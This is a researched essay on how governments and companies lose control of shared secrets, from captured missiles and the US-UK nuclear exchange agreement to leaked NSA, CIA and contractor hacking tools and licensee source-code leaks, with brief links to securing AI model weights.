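Some weapons fall into enemy hands even though the holder has followed every rule. In 1958 a Taiwanese pilot fired an American Sidewinder missile at a Chinese fighter, and it lodged in the aircraft without exploding. The Soviet Union obtained the missile and copied it as the K-13. Better storage or more frequent counts would not have prevented the loss, because Taiwan had used the missile as intended.

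Anti-tamper design is mainly meant to keep a skilled laboratory from learning a weapon's secrets until the United States has something better. Engineers may encrypt the weapon's software, coat its chips so that removing the coating destroys them, or fit sensors that erase the memory when someone opens the casing. The Pentagon keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't judge how long these measures would delay a laboratory.

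### When the holder stops cooperating

| Control | What happens if the holder stops cooperating |
|---|---|
| Changing the keys | Still protects new messages, if the owner knows about the loss |
| Withholding new keys | Still works, and quickly |
| Anti-tamper design | Still works until someone defeats it |
| Withholding spare parts and updates | Still works, but slowly |
| Certifying the storage site | Protects the weapon only while the holder maintains the site |
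| Inventories and inspections | Stop, although the refusal is itself a warning |
| Two-person rules | Fail if the people or their commanders ignore them |
| Emergency destruction | Does not happen |
| Promises not to retransfer | Depend on diplomatic pressure |

The loss of spare parts can take effect slowly, as Iran's F-14 fighters show. Iran received 79 of the American jets while it was an ally, before the 1979 revolution. After the revolution, Washington cut off spare parts and support and could no longer inspect the jets. Iran kept some of them flying for more than four decades by taking parts from others, making its own and buying on the black market. In 2007 the Pentagon was still having its retired F-14s shredded so that their parts would not reach Iran.

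A copied weights file needs no spare parts, so a developer that wants to be able to cut off a customer that has its model needs something like the cipher machine's key. This is part of the appeal of confidential computing.

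## Sharing nuclear weapon designs between allies: the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement

The United States has exchanged nuclear weapon designs with Britain since 1958 under the Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA), even though it can't take back a design it has shared by changing a key or withholding spare parts. Earlier sharing, during the Second World War, had ended badly.

### Klaus Fuchs and the cut-off

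In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to pass information about it to anyone else without each other's consent. British scientists then joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British subject in 1942. The Americans accepted a British assurance that he was reliable, although MI5, Britain's security service, had reports that he had been a Communist in Germany.

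Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. In June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union's first bomb closely copied four years later. He came under suspicion only in 1949, when American codebreakers read wartime Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950, and a London court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. At least two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviets, so excluding the British would not have kept the bomb secret.

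Congress had already ended nearly all nuclear exchange with other countries, including Britain, before Fuchs confessed. It did so through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, when few members knew what Roosevelt had promised at Quebec. The act created a category of secret called Restricted Data, which according to the Federation of American Scientists covers all data on making or using atomic weapons that officials have not declassified. British and American officials were discussing a new arrangement when Fuchs confessed, and his case helped end the talks.

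Britain built a bomb anyway and tested it in October 1952. A limited agreement followed in 1955, but it ruled out any transfer of weapons or of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium (Foreign Office, 1955). American law still restricted even data about Britain's own bombs. In January 1957 the US Air Force wanted to exchange data with Britain on the weapons Britain would test that spring. According to a letter in the online archive of ICAAD (1957), an advocacy group, two American agencies first had to decide jointly that they could release such data to the British. The Air Force expected to learn a good deal about British weapons in return.

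### The "substantial progress" test

Britain exploded a megaton-range hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Washington. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act the following summer, and the two governments signed the MDA on 3 July 1958.

Under the amended law, now in the U.S. Code, the President can approve an exchange of Restricted Data on atomic weapons with another country if:

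- the country contributes substantially to the common defence under an international arrangement;
- the exchange will help American defence and not put it at "unreasonable risk";
- the country needs the data to improve its ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons;
- it has already made "substantial progress" in developing them.

The congressional committee responsible for the bill explained that, to qualify, an ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, with its own laboratories, factories and test site. A few test explosions would not be enough. Only Britain met this standard in 1958.

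The last condition limits what the United States can lose if the alliance ends. Britain already had bombs, so American designs could help it make better ones but would not create a new nuclear power. The condition protects much less against leaks, because a drawing with little new to a British weapons designer could save a country without a bomb years of work. The condition also gave other allies a reason to develop their own weapons first, which Congress did not want.

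Allies that failed the test got much less. The 1959 agreement between the United States and West Germany (United Nations Treaty Series, *Abkommen USA BRD Zusammenarbeit auf dem Gebiet der Verwendung von Atomenergie*, 1960) let the Germans have some parts of nuclear weapon delivery systems for training. It barred the transfer of parts of the weapons themselves, even non-nuclear ones.

### What the agreement allows

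The original MDA, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), covered information and the sale of one submarine reactor with its fuel. The reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's first nuclear submarine. The Foreign Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1959) added weapon parts and nuclear materials. The current terms are in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), an unofficial compilation:

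| What may cross | Direction | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information for defence plans, training, judging enemies' capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors | Both ways | Both governments decide that it is necessary |
| Information on weapon design and manufacture | Both ways | The owner decides, after consulting the recipient, that the recipient needs it to improve its weapons work |
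| Non-nuclear parts of weapons | To Britain | They improve British training and readiness |
| Nuclear materials | Both ways | The governments agree amounts and terms |
| Naval reactors, their fuel and related information | Both ways | The supplier accepts the terms |
| Complete nuclear weapons | Neither way | Prohibited |

The recipient must give "full security protection" to everything classified, and neither country may let its security standards fall below those in force when the agreement began. The owner can specify which categories of people may have access. The recipient may not pass anything to a third country unless the owner has authorised this under its own laws or says it has already given that country the same information.

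The rules for materials are looser in one respect. If Britain mixes American uranium with its own, it can use the mixture for something else, as long as it keeps an equal amount for the agreed purpose. A similar rule would not work for designs, because keeping one copy secure does not make up for losing control of another.

The owner does not guarantee that its information is accurate or complete, and the recipient uses it at its own risk. If the recipient bases an invention on the information, the owner gets the patent rights in its own country and a free licence elsewhere for government and defence purposes.

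Most of the agreement lasts until both countries decide to end it, but either country can stop the exchange of information on its own. In 1958 it could do so only at the end of a ten-year term or of a later five-year term. The current text requires one year's notice. After termination, the recipient must keep protecting what it has received, but the text does not require it to return or destroy anything. The agreement also does not give either country a right to inspect the other's laboratories, though their separate security arrangements may.

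### Joint working groups and the approval of exchanges

Scientists do much of the sharing in joint working groups, which a British minister called the "focal points for technical exchanges" in the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Mutual Defence Agreement*). According to Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*, group 41 dealt with warhead accidents and group 42 with "nuclear weapon code development", meaning work on the programs that simulate how a weapon behaves. So the two countries have probably shared source code as well as drawings.

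The groups held between 181 and 226 meetings a year from 1998 to 2001, nearly two-thirds of them in the United States. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* lists the main participants as Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) and the American laboratories Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos. Los Alamos now also runs a closed AI model on a classified computer.

Scientists who belong to a group are not entitled to everything the other side knows about its subject. In the US, the Joint Atomic Information Exchange Group (JAIEG) decides whether particular atomic information may be shared with a foreign government. An office of the Joint Staff, the military's central planning staff, sponsors the request if it wants to share something. According to an older instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the strategy directorate then prepares a memorandum for JAIEG. The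 Department of Defense says naval reactor information for Britain follows a separate route.

JAIEG also keeps records. According to a description of its files at the National Archives, they include research reports, conference proceedings and minutes of what people told each other during approved visits. If a British scientist turned out to be a spy, American investigators could start with these records to work out what he might have learned.

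### The end of the ten-year renewals

Article III bis, which covers weapon parts and materials, was first set to expire at the end of 1969, and since the 1980s the two governments had renewed it every ten years. In July 2024 they signed an amendment that removed the expiry date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024". The amendment took effect on 14 November, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

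The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) also allows Britain to supply naval reactor technology to the United States. The old text provided only for American supplies to Britain. The agreement now expressly covers unclassified technical data under either country's export controls, such as the ITAR.

The expiry date had given Parliament a regular occasion to examine the agreement. At a hearing recorded in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Ministry of Defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid described the American side of the change as "good housekeeping". Lord Boateng asked whether removing a chance for scrutiny was housekeeping. Pitt-Rashid withdrew the word and conceded that keeping the date would be no great disadvantage. The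 committee asked the government to report to Parliament on the agreement every ten years instead, according to UK Parliament's *UK's nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee* (2024).

David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, was harsher, saying that the aim was to put the agreement "beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity" (quoted in Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024)). The old arrangement had not guaranteed much accountability either. During the previous renewal, in 2014, an MP complained that the Commons was debating it only in time set aside for backbenchers (Hansard (2014)).

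### Why the agreement has lasted

Britain sends nuclear materials to the United States as well as receiving them, and its scientists can check American work. Few people are allowed to see a secret warhead design, so a second group of qualified critics is valuable, particularly since both countries stopped test explosions in the early 1990s. Pitt-Rashid nevertheless told the Lords that Britain gained more than the United States and had saved a lot of money, though he couldn't say how much.

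The two countries also classify and protect secrets in similar ways. After the Fuchs case, and partly under American pressure, Britain introduced more thorough checks on people with access to atomic secrets. The agreement lists which security markings in each country count as classified. As a result, each government knows roughly how the other will treat a document, although the clearances are not infallible.

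Britain also has more to lose from a serious breach of trust than the United States does. It draws its Trident missiles from an American stock under a separate agreement, and a breach could endanger both that supply and the exchange of designs. The United States would lose a useful partner but could carry on alone. This imbalance probably protects American secrets better than any clause in the Mutual Defence Agreement, which leaves disputes to "mutual consultations" and provides no court or arbitrator.

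It is hard to say which of these reasons matters most. Pitt-Rashid called the arrangement unique in its breadth and depth, so there is no similar alliance missing one of them to compare it with.

### Dependence and disarmament

Some critics regard Britain's reliance on the United States as the agreement's main drawback. BASIC (2004), a research group on nuclear policy, did not believe that the collaboration still benefited both countries. At the 2024 hearing, Lord Howell asked whether Britain was in danger of looking like America's "poodle". Pitt-Rashid answered that the prime minister alone controls the British deterrent, though he accepted that maintaining it without American help would probably cost more.

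Both can be right, since a prime minister may be able to order a launch without American permission even if Britain would struggle to maintain its weapons over decades without American support. The F-35 partners have a similar problem, but Britain knows far more about its warheads than about the jet's software.

Other critics say the agreement violates the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and obliges its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* cites a 2004 opinion by the lawyers Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin. They thought it "strongly arguable" that renewing the MDA breached the treaty, because renewal implied that Britain would continue and even improve its nuclear programme. Seven MPs raised a similar concern in September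 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* replies that the MDA does not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them. This is a good answer on transfers, which the agreement explicitly prohibits, but it doesn't address the duty to negotiate disarmament. Pitt-Rashid said that Britain remained committed to its disarmament obligations, but when a peer asked what it had done in the past ten years, he offered to write to the committee.

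### Has anything leaked?

No American warhead design is publicly confirmed to have reached a third country through Britain since 1958. The nearest known case involved the Portland spy ring, whose members sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union and were arrested by British police in January 1961. The secrets reportedly included details of the submarine HMS *Dreadnought*, but it is unclear whether any concerned its American reactor.

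The United States has had trouble protecting weapon secrets at home, and an owner's own staff can evidently be as great a risk as an ally's. In 1999 investigators discovered that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had copied weapon simulation codes onto portable tapes. The FBI never found some of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

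Outsiders can't conclude much from the lack of known leaks through Britain. JAIEG's files are classified, and either government would have good reasons to hide a loss from its own legislature and from the country that gained the design. Even basic facts can be hard to get. When an MP asked in 1999 for a list of working groups with the US Department of Defense, the defence secretary replied that the information was "not held centrally" (Hansard (1999)).

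The governments themselves might not know about a leak. Fuchs spied for about eight years, and the evidence that exposed him came from Soviet telegrams rather than from any check at the laboratories where he worked. JAIEG's records would not show that someone had photographed a drawing, just as the Navy's inventories did not show that John Walker was copying documents.

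## Leaks of cyber tools from government custody

American intelligence agencies have also lost copies of their own hacking software without noticing, and in several cases the public found out. Much of this software consisted of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in someone else's product. An exploit is most valuable while the product's maker doesn't know about the flaw and so can't fix it. Writing an exploit takes much more time and skill than using a stolen one.

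### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools on the internet. According to NTD, it was also offering to sell tools stolen from the NSA. The group kept publishing over the following months, and on 14 April 2017 it released tools for taking over Windows computers. They included EternalBlue, which the NSA had used for more than five years.

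In the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report, former NSA employees said that officials had discussed whether the flaw EternalBlue exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw secret, and one former employee called the intelligence the tool produced "unreal". In the early years the tool often crashed the computers it attacked, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target, but this rule could not stop anyone from copying the file.

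Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Fortune (2017) described the group as "widely believed to be a front for the Russian government". An insider may have supplied the files, or an outsider may have broken into a computer that held them. Closer checks on staff might have helped in the first case but not the second, so the public can't tell which of the NSA's controls failed.

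The NSA limited the damage by warning Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Windows tools leaked. A former senior official told the Post that the government decided to alert vendors after the first release in August 2016, because the tools had by then lost some of their intelligence value. It is unclear when Microsoft got its warning. The national security blog emptywheel (2017) counted at least 96 days before the April release in which the NSA could have told the company about these particular files.

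The account of the warning comes from former officials, and The Hill noted that the government had not publicly acknowledged making the tool. On the day of the April release, Microsoft said that nobody except reporters had contacted it about the Shadow Brokers' material. But the company soon announced it had already fixed most of the flaws, which suggests that someone had told it about them. The NSA could have described the flaws without mentioning the Shadow Brokers.

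### Harold Martin

Less than an hour before the first release, NSA contractor Harold Martin sent Twitter messages to Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company whose products the United States later banned. He asked for a meeting and referred to something urgent. Kaspersky told the NSA, and the tip led to a search warrant, according to Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019). That August, FBI agents found about 50 terabytes of data and six boxes of paper at Martin's home near Baltimore, some of it in a shed and on the back seat of his car.

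Martin had worked for at least seven contractors and had been taking secrets home since the 1990s. He did so despite having held high security clearances and received training in protecting classified material, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

Former officials told the Post that he had taken almost the whole library of NSA hacking tools, and that the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to ones he had. But the group went on publishing while he was in jail, and prosecutors never publicly tied him to it. His lawyers said there was no evidence that he had shared anything. There is also no public evidence that someone stole the files from him, though that is possible. He pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defence information, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

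The FBI recovered the drives, but prosecutors told the court that the government often has to treat such material as compromised and change or abandon programmes, presumably because it can't prove that nobody else made a copy.

Martin's lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder rather than a spy. Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer, took highly classified documents home to catch up on work and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison. Screening for disloyalty or debt could easily miss both men.

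### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Neither the NSA nor Microsoft could make hospitals and companies install the patch, whereas a navy can order its ships to replace a captured key. On 12 May 2017, two months after the patch came out, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread through unpatched computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom.

Johnson (2017), in *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack*, reported that WannaCry hit 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. He quoted KnowBe4, a firm that helps companies avoid fraudulent emails, which estimated losses of more than $1 billion in the first four days. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* reported that Cyence, a cyber risk modeling firm, put the potential cost at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions. By July, Reuters (2017)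 was citing a figure of $8 billion.

These totals vary so widely that none is very reliable. The best-founded figure covers a single victim, Britain's National Health Service. The country's health department estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million, including about £19 million in lost patient care, but this was only a "broad estimate", according to ITPro's *WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, report estimates*.

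NotPetya followed in June 2017. Russia's military aimed it at Ukraine, and it spread around the world. In February 2018 the White House blamed Russia for "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The better-known figure of over $10 billion comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired (quoted in Xanni, 2018).

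A list on the magazine site Zinio gives losses for six companies, starting with $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $400 million at FedEx. They add up to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the White House total. The White House does not appear to have published how it arrived at the rest.

Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infected computers, because 80 per cent of the $10 billion would leave only $2 billion for the rest of the world, less than those six companies lost.

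According to Smarter MSP, a blog for companies that run other firms' computers, NotPetya used both EternalBlue and a second tool, which did not come from the NSA and which endangered even computers with Microsoft's patch. Russia could therefore have attacked Ukraine without EternalBlue, though probably with less effect. The $10 billion is better read as an upper limit on what the leak contributed than as an estimate of it.

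### Vault 7

The CIA lost its tools to an employee. Joshua Schulte wrote software for its Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign computers, and for a time he helped to administer a server there. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* sets out what happened:

- **March 2016:** Managers moved Schulte to another branch after disputes with a colleague.
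- **April 2016:** He gave himself back administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered the transfer of such rights from developers to another division. But he had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before he lost his rights.
- **20 April 2016:** After his colleagues had left the office, he used that session to copy the entire archive of tools from the backups. He then deleted hundreds of log files.
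- **By 5 May 2016:** He had sent the files to WikiLeaks from home and wiped his computer's drives.
- **7 March 2017:** WikiLeaks began to publish them under the name Vault 7.

The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, 321 days after Schulte copied the files. It had caught him abusing his access before the theft, but its response left the open session in place.

According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), nobody noticed sooner because the agency didn't monitor what users did on the network. Staff shared administrators' passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The agency hadn't separated most of its sensitive tools from one another, so someone who needed one could probably reach many. The network still met all the agency's requirements at the time.

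Without monitoring, the CIA also could not work out exactly what it had lost. The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. The task force inferred this partly from WikiLeaks' choice to publish older versions of tools when newer ones in the folder would have been easier to use.

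Juries convicted Schulte in three trials: in March 2020 of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, in July 2022 of the theft and the leak, and in September 2023 of offences involving child sexual abuse images. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison for all these crimes. Most of the sentence was for the leak, according to Fortune (2024). While awaiting trial, Schulte had sent reporters a document that a protective order barred him from sharing, and had used smuggled phones to email classified information to one of them. Protective orders work on lawyers because they have careers to protect, but this one did little to restrain Schulte.

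The government said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) called the leaks "largely inconsequential", because most of the documents were manuals for old tools. Both could be right, because a manual may be of little use to an attacker but still help a target recognise the tool, which the CIA then has to replace.

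### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Governments also buy hacking tools from contractors, which keep copies of what they sell. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, the division of the American defence company L3Harris that makes such tools for the US government and selected allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Over about three years, he had taken eight components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that resells exploits to customers including the Russian government.

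Williams signed several contracts for payment, first for the components and then for continuing support, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, said the price was up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Williams may not have received the full amount, since the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

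In February 2026 he was sentenced to 87 months. In May a judge ordered him to pay the company another $10 million (Blasting News, *Ex manager L3Harris dovrà versare altri 10 milioni per hacking tool venduti*, 2026). His lawyers said the tools were not classified (ClearanceJobs, 2026), and prosecutors charged him under trade-secret law rather than with espionage.

Williams sold his files to a buyer with good reason to keep them secret, whereas Schulte gave his to an organisation that wanted to publish them. The announcement of Williams's sentence does not describe how investigators caught him.

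The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentence. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the Treasury said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

A week later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a toolkit for breaking into older iPhones. Google had found a customer of a surveillance company using it first, then suspected Russian spies who targeted Ukrainians, and finally criminals operating from China. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the toolkit, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026).

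That makes Williams an obvious suspect, but the link is unproven. The tools he sold have not been publicly identified, and Google said it was unclear how Coruna had spread. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* expresses the same reservation about TechCrunch's report. If Trenchant supplied the toolkit to governments, one of them could instead have lost its copy.

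### How the losses compare

| | Shadow Brokers | Martin | Vault 7 | Trenchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Unknown | A contractor took files home | An employee copied the backups | A manager sold files to a broker |
| Time to discovery | Unknown | Almost 20 years | 321 days | Up to about three years |
| Who discovered it | Unclear; the group revealed it to the public | Kaspersky's tip led the FBI to him | WikiLeaks revealed it by publishing | Not explained at sentencing |
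| What was recoverable | Computers, if their owners installed the repair in time | The drives and papers, but not confidence in their secrecy | None of the published files | Some of the money |
| Control that would have mattered | Earlier warnings to vendors, which would have reduced the damage | Limits on copying, and searches at the exit | Monitoring of users, and closing open sessions along with the rights | A second person's approval for copying, even by managers |

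The last row is a judgement, because the agencies and L3Harris have published little about their defences. Counting the files would not have exposed any of these thefts, just as the Navy's inventories did not expose John Walker.

Clearances did not prevent the Martin and Schulte thefts either. Both men had permission to be in the building and to use much of what they took. Limits on how much one person can copy would have hindered them whatever their motives, although such limits also slow honest work. The CIA's task force blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security.

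### Can governments keep secrets?

The public mostly hears about a collection of hacking tools when someone loses it, so these cases don't show that governments can't keep such tools secret. An agency could have guarded many other collections for decades without anyone reporting it. The NSA may have kept EternalBlue to itself for several years, but this is uncertain because the date of the theft isn't public.

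Secrecy also hides failures. The CIA task force wrote that if the files had been stolen for a hostile state and not published, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". Suppose two agencies each hold 50 collections of tools. The first loses one, which WikiLeaks publishes, and the second loses five to a foreign intelligence service that tells nobody. The second agency would look safer to anyone judging by the news. The number of known leaks therefore can't show how often agencies lose their tools, and the true rate could be lower or higher than the headlines suggest.

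The cases may also leave out thefts that agencies caught themselves and the public never heard about, such as when a guard found a drive in someone's bag.

Audits are better evidence than known leaks, because they also examine systems from which no theft is known. The CIA's task force met only because of a leak, but it found that the agency would have been just as unable to detect a theft of "the vast majority of data" on its mission systems, the networks its operational units ran for themselves. Nextgov reported in 2019, six years after Edward Snowden's leaks, that an inspector general's report had found the NSA still had not introduced three procedures against insider threats.

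An owner considering placing secret files with a government would therefore learn more from a recent audit of the network that will hold them than from a list of famous leaks. Such audits are hard to get. The CIA's report reached the public only after it became evidence in a court case about the stolen tools. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

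## Leaks through licensees, partners and customers

Companies that share source code rarely see an audit of the networks that will hold it, because those networks belong to licensees, partners and customers. Some of these outsiders have leaked what they held, and others have been blamed for leaks that probably began elsewhere.

### Windows source code

Mainsoft, a firm in San Jose, California, made tools that let Windows programs run on Unix computers. It had licensed Windows source code from Microsoft since 1994. On 12 February 2004 Microsoft learned that parts of the source code of Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were on the internet.

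The leaked files contained evidence pointing to Mainsoft. *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (Mook, 2004) reports that there were 30,915 files, dated 25 July 2000 and apparently taken from a Linux computer that Mainsoft used for development. According to *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft* (Fisher, 2004), several files mentioned Mainsoft and one included its email address. Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake told Fisher that framing Mainsoft would have taken a lot of effort. He thought it more likely that someone had broken into a badly protected machine. Mainsoft promised to cooperate with investigators but didn't explain what had happened.

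That is good evidence that the code came from Mainsoft's copy, but nobody has publicly identified the thief. William Genovese, a Connecticut man, went to prison only for selling copies of the code after it leaked. If the theft happened soon after the date on the files, more than three years passed before Microsoft found out.

The damage seems to have been small. *Source Code Leak Raises Issues* (Cherry, 2004) reported Microsoft's view that the leaked part was too small to build a running version of Windows. Within days, someone studying the code reported a way to attack Internet Explorer. Microsoft (2004) replied that it had already found this flaw itself and fixed it in the latest version, though users of older versions were still exposed.

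Microsoft also said the leak was unrelated to its Government Security Program and to the Shared Source Initiative, under which it licenses code to selected customers, governments and partners. In the next leak, in June 2017, part of the Windows 10 source code appeared on the file server of Beta Archive, a site for collectors of old Windows versions, as SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked Online* reported. Microsoft confirmed that these files belonged to the Shared Source Initiative.

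But Microsoft did not publicly name a licensee that had lost the files. At about the same time, British police arrested two men on suspicion of hacking into Microsoft's servers, and Windows Central's *A tiny bit of Windows 10 source code has leaked online* reported that it was unclear whether the arrests and the leak were connected. Microsoft has its own copy of everything it shares, so the files could have come from a partner or from Microsoft.

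Even less is known about the Windows XP source code that someone posted on the message board 4chan in September 2020. Security researchers thought it looked genuine. According to Windows Central's *Alleged Windows XP source code leaked, spread on 4chan*, the archive also contained code for Windows NT 3.5 and the first Xbox that had leaked that May. Whoever assembled the archive was evidently collecting leaked code and may not have stolen any of it.

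### Symantec and the Indian servers

In January 2012 a group calling itself the Lords of Dharmaraja said it had taken source code for Symantec's security products from Indian military servers. According to Silicon UK, the group claimed to have found code there from a dozen companies that had agreed to share it with Indian intelligence. If true, this would be the clearest known case of a government losing source code that a vendor had entrusted to it.

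Symantec at first seemed to support the story, saying that hackers had breached a "third party" and not its own network. On 17 January it changed its account, saying it now believed the code came from a theft in 2006. Rashid (2012) reported in *Symantec Confirms Source Code Stolen in 2006 Breach It Didn’t Know About* that the thieves had broken into Symantec's own servers. The company had been unaware of the theft for more than five years and was still trying to work out how it happened.

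The Indian connection therefore depends on the claims of the hackers, who wanted publicity. But Symantec's account doesn't explain how code stolen in 2006 reached this group. Symantec had also earlier described the code as four and five years old, which would make some of it slightly newer than the theft. Some of the code may have come from a second source, but nobody has produced good evidence of one.

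Symantec told most customers not to worry because the code was old. It made an exception for users of its remote-control program, pcAnywhere, who it said might face "a slightly increased security risk", according to SecurityWeek's *Symantec Says Norton Source Code Was Stolen in 2006 Attack*. About a week later, Symantec advised them to switch the program off until it fixed the flaws. John Viega, who used to run antivirus development at McAfee, doubted the general reassurance. He told Rashid that Symantec was unlikely to have completely rewritten its antivirus software in six years, and that flaws can survive in a product for decades.

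### Coffee County

In Coffee County, Georgia, local election officials let outsiders copy the voting software. The state had bought the system from Dominion Voting Systems and supplied the same equipment to all 159 counties. On 7 January 2021, four employees of SullivanStrickler, a data-forensics company, spent about seven hours copying the contents of the county's machines. They worked under a contract with Sidney Powell, a lawyer who disputed the result of the 2020 presidential election. The county's election director and a member of its election board were in the office with them.

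*Declaration of Kevin Skoglund* (Skoglund, 2022) gives the most detailed account. Skoglund was an expert witness for voters suing Georgia over the system, so his opinions on the danger come from one side, but he based his account of the copying on security video, messages, download logs and the copied data. The team took complete copies of the server that sets up elections and totals the votes, the scanner for postal ballots and the installation files for the touchscreen machines. These were presumably binaries rather than source code, but they were still useful to the recipients. One of them, Doug Logan, converted the server's contents into a virtual machine that others could run and examine.

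Skoglund traced how the copies spread:

- Between January and February 2021, six people downloaded files from SullivanStrickler's file-sharing site.
- In April the company sent a hard drive by courier to Michigan, where one of three recipients made another copy.
- In June another man downloaded the files using a login that one of the first six had lent him.

He counted at least ten recipients from seven organisations, and thought some had passed the files on. He concluded that nobody could regain control of the software.

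Windows had recorded the two USB devices that the team plugged into the server, but nobody seems to have checked. The copying came to light because a participant, the bail bondsman Scott Hall, boasted about it to Marilyn Marks, whose group was one of the plaintiffs. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *He boasted about breaching election computers, forever linking Fulton and Coffee County*, Marks said she told the state but nobody seemed interested. The county denied having the security video but eventually handed it over.

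Hall and Powell pleaded guilty in 2023 to charges connected with the breach, while the election director and a local party official pleaded not guilty, Lawfare reported. Prosecutors dropped the case against the remaining defendants in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order* (2023) criticised the state's review of the breach as delayed and incomplete. At the trial of the voters' lawsuit, the computer scientist Alex Halderman testified that the spread of the software had increased the risk to future elections. But the judge dismissed the suit because the voters lacked standing, and the same court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) makes no findings of fact, so the court did not decide how much the leak endangered elections.

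The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that incidents similar to the one in Coffee County had led to indictments in Colorado and an investigation in Michigan. Dominion could not have prevented the Georgia copying by vetting its customer, because the customer was the state and the people who gave access worked for a county.

### Does secure software need secret source code?

Microsoft has argued that a source-code leak does little harm to its users' security. It made this case most fully after Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Microsoft was a SolarWinds customer, and in December 2020 it disclosed that the intruders had used an employee account to view its source code.

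Microsoft (2020) said that it makes source code widely viewable inside the company. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, it said that it designs its defences on the assumption that attackers know the code, so viewing the code "isn't tied to elevation of risk".

Two months later, Microsoft (2021) reported that the intruders had started viewing files in late November. They usually looked at only a few files in each collection, but they also downloaded code for small parts of Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), Intune (its service for managing companies' devices) and Exchange (its email server). Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys.

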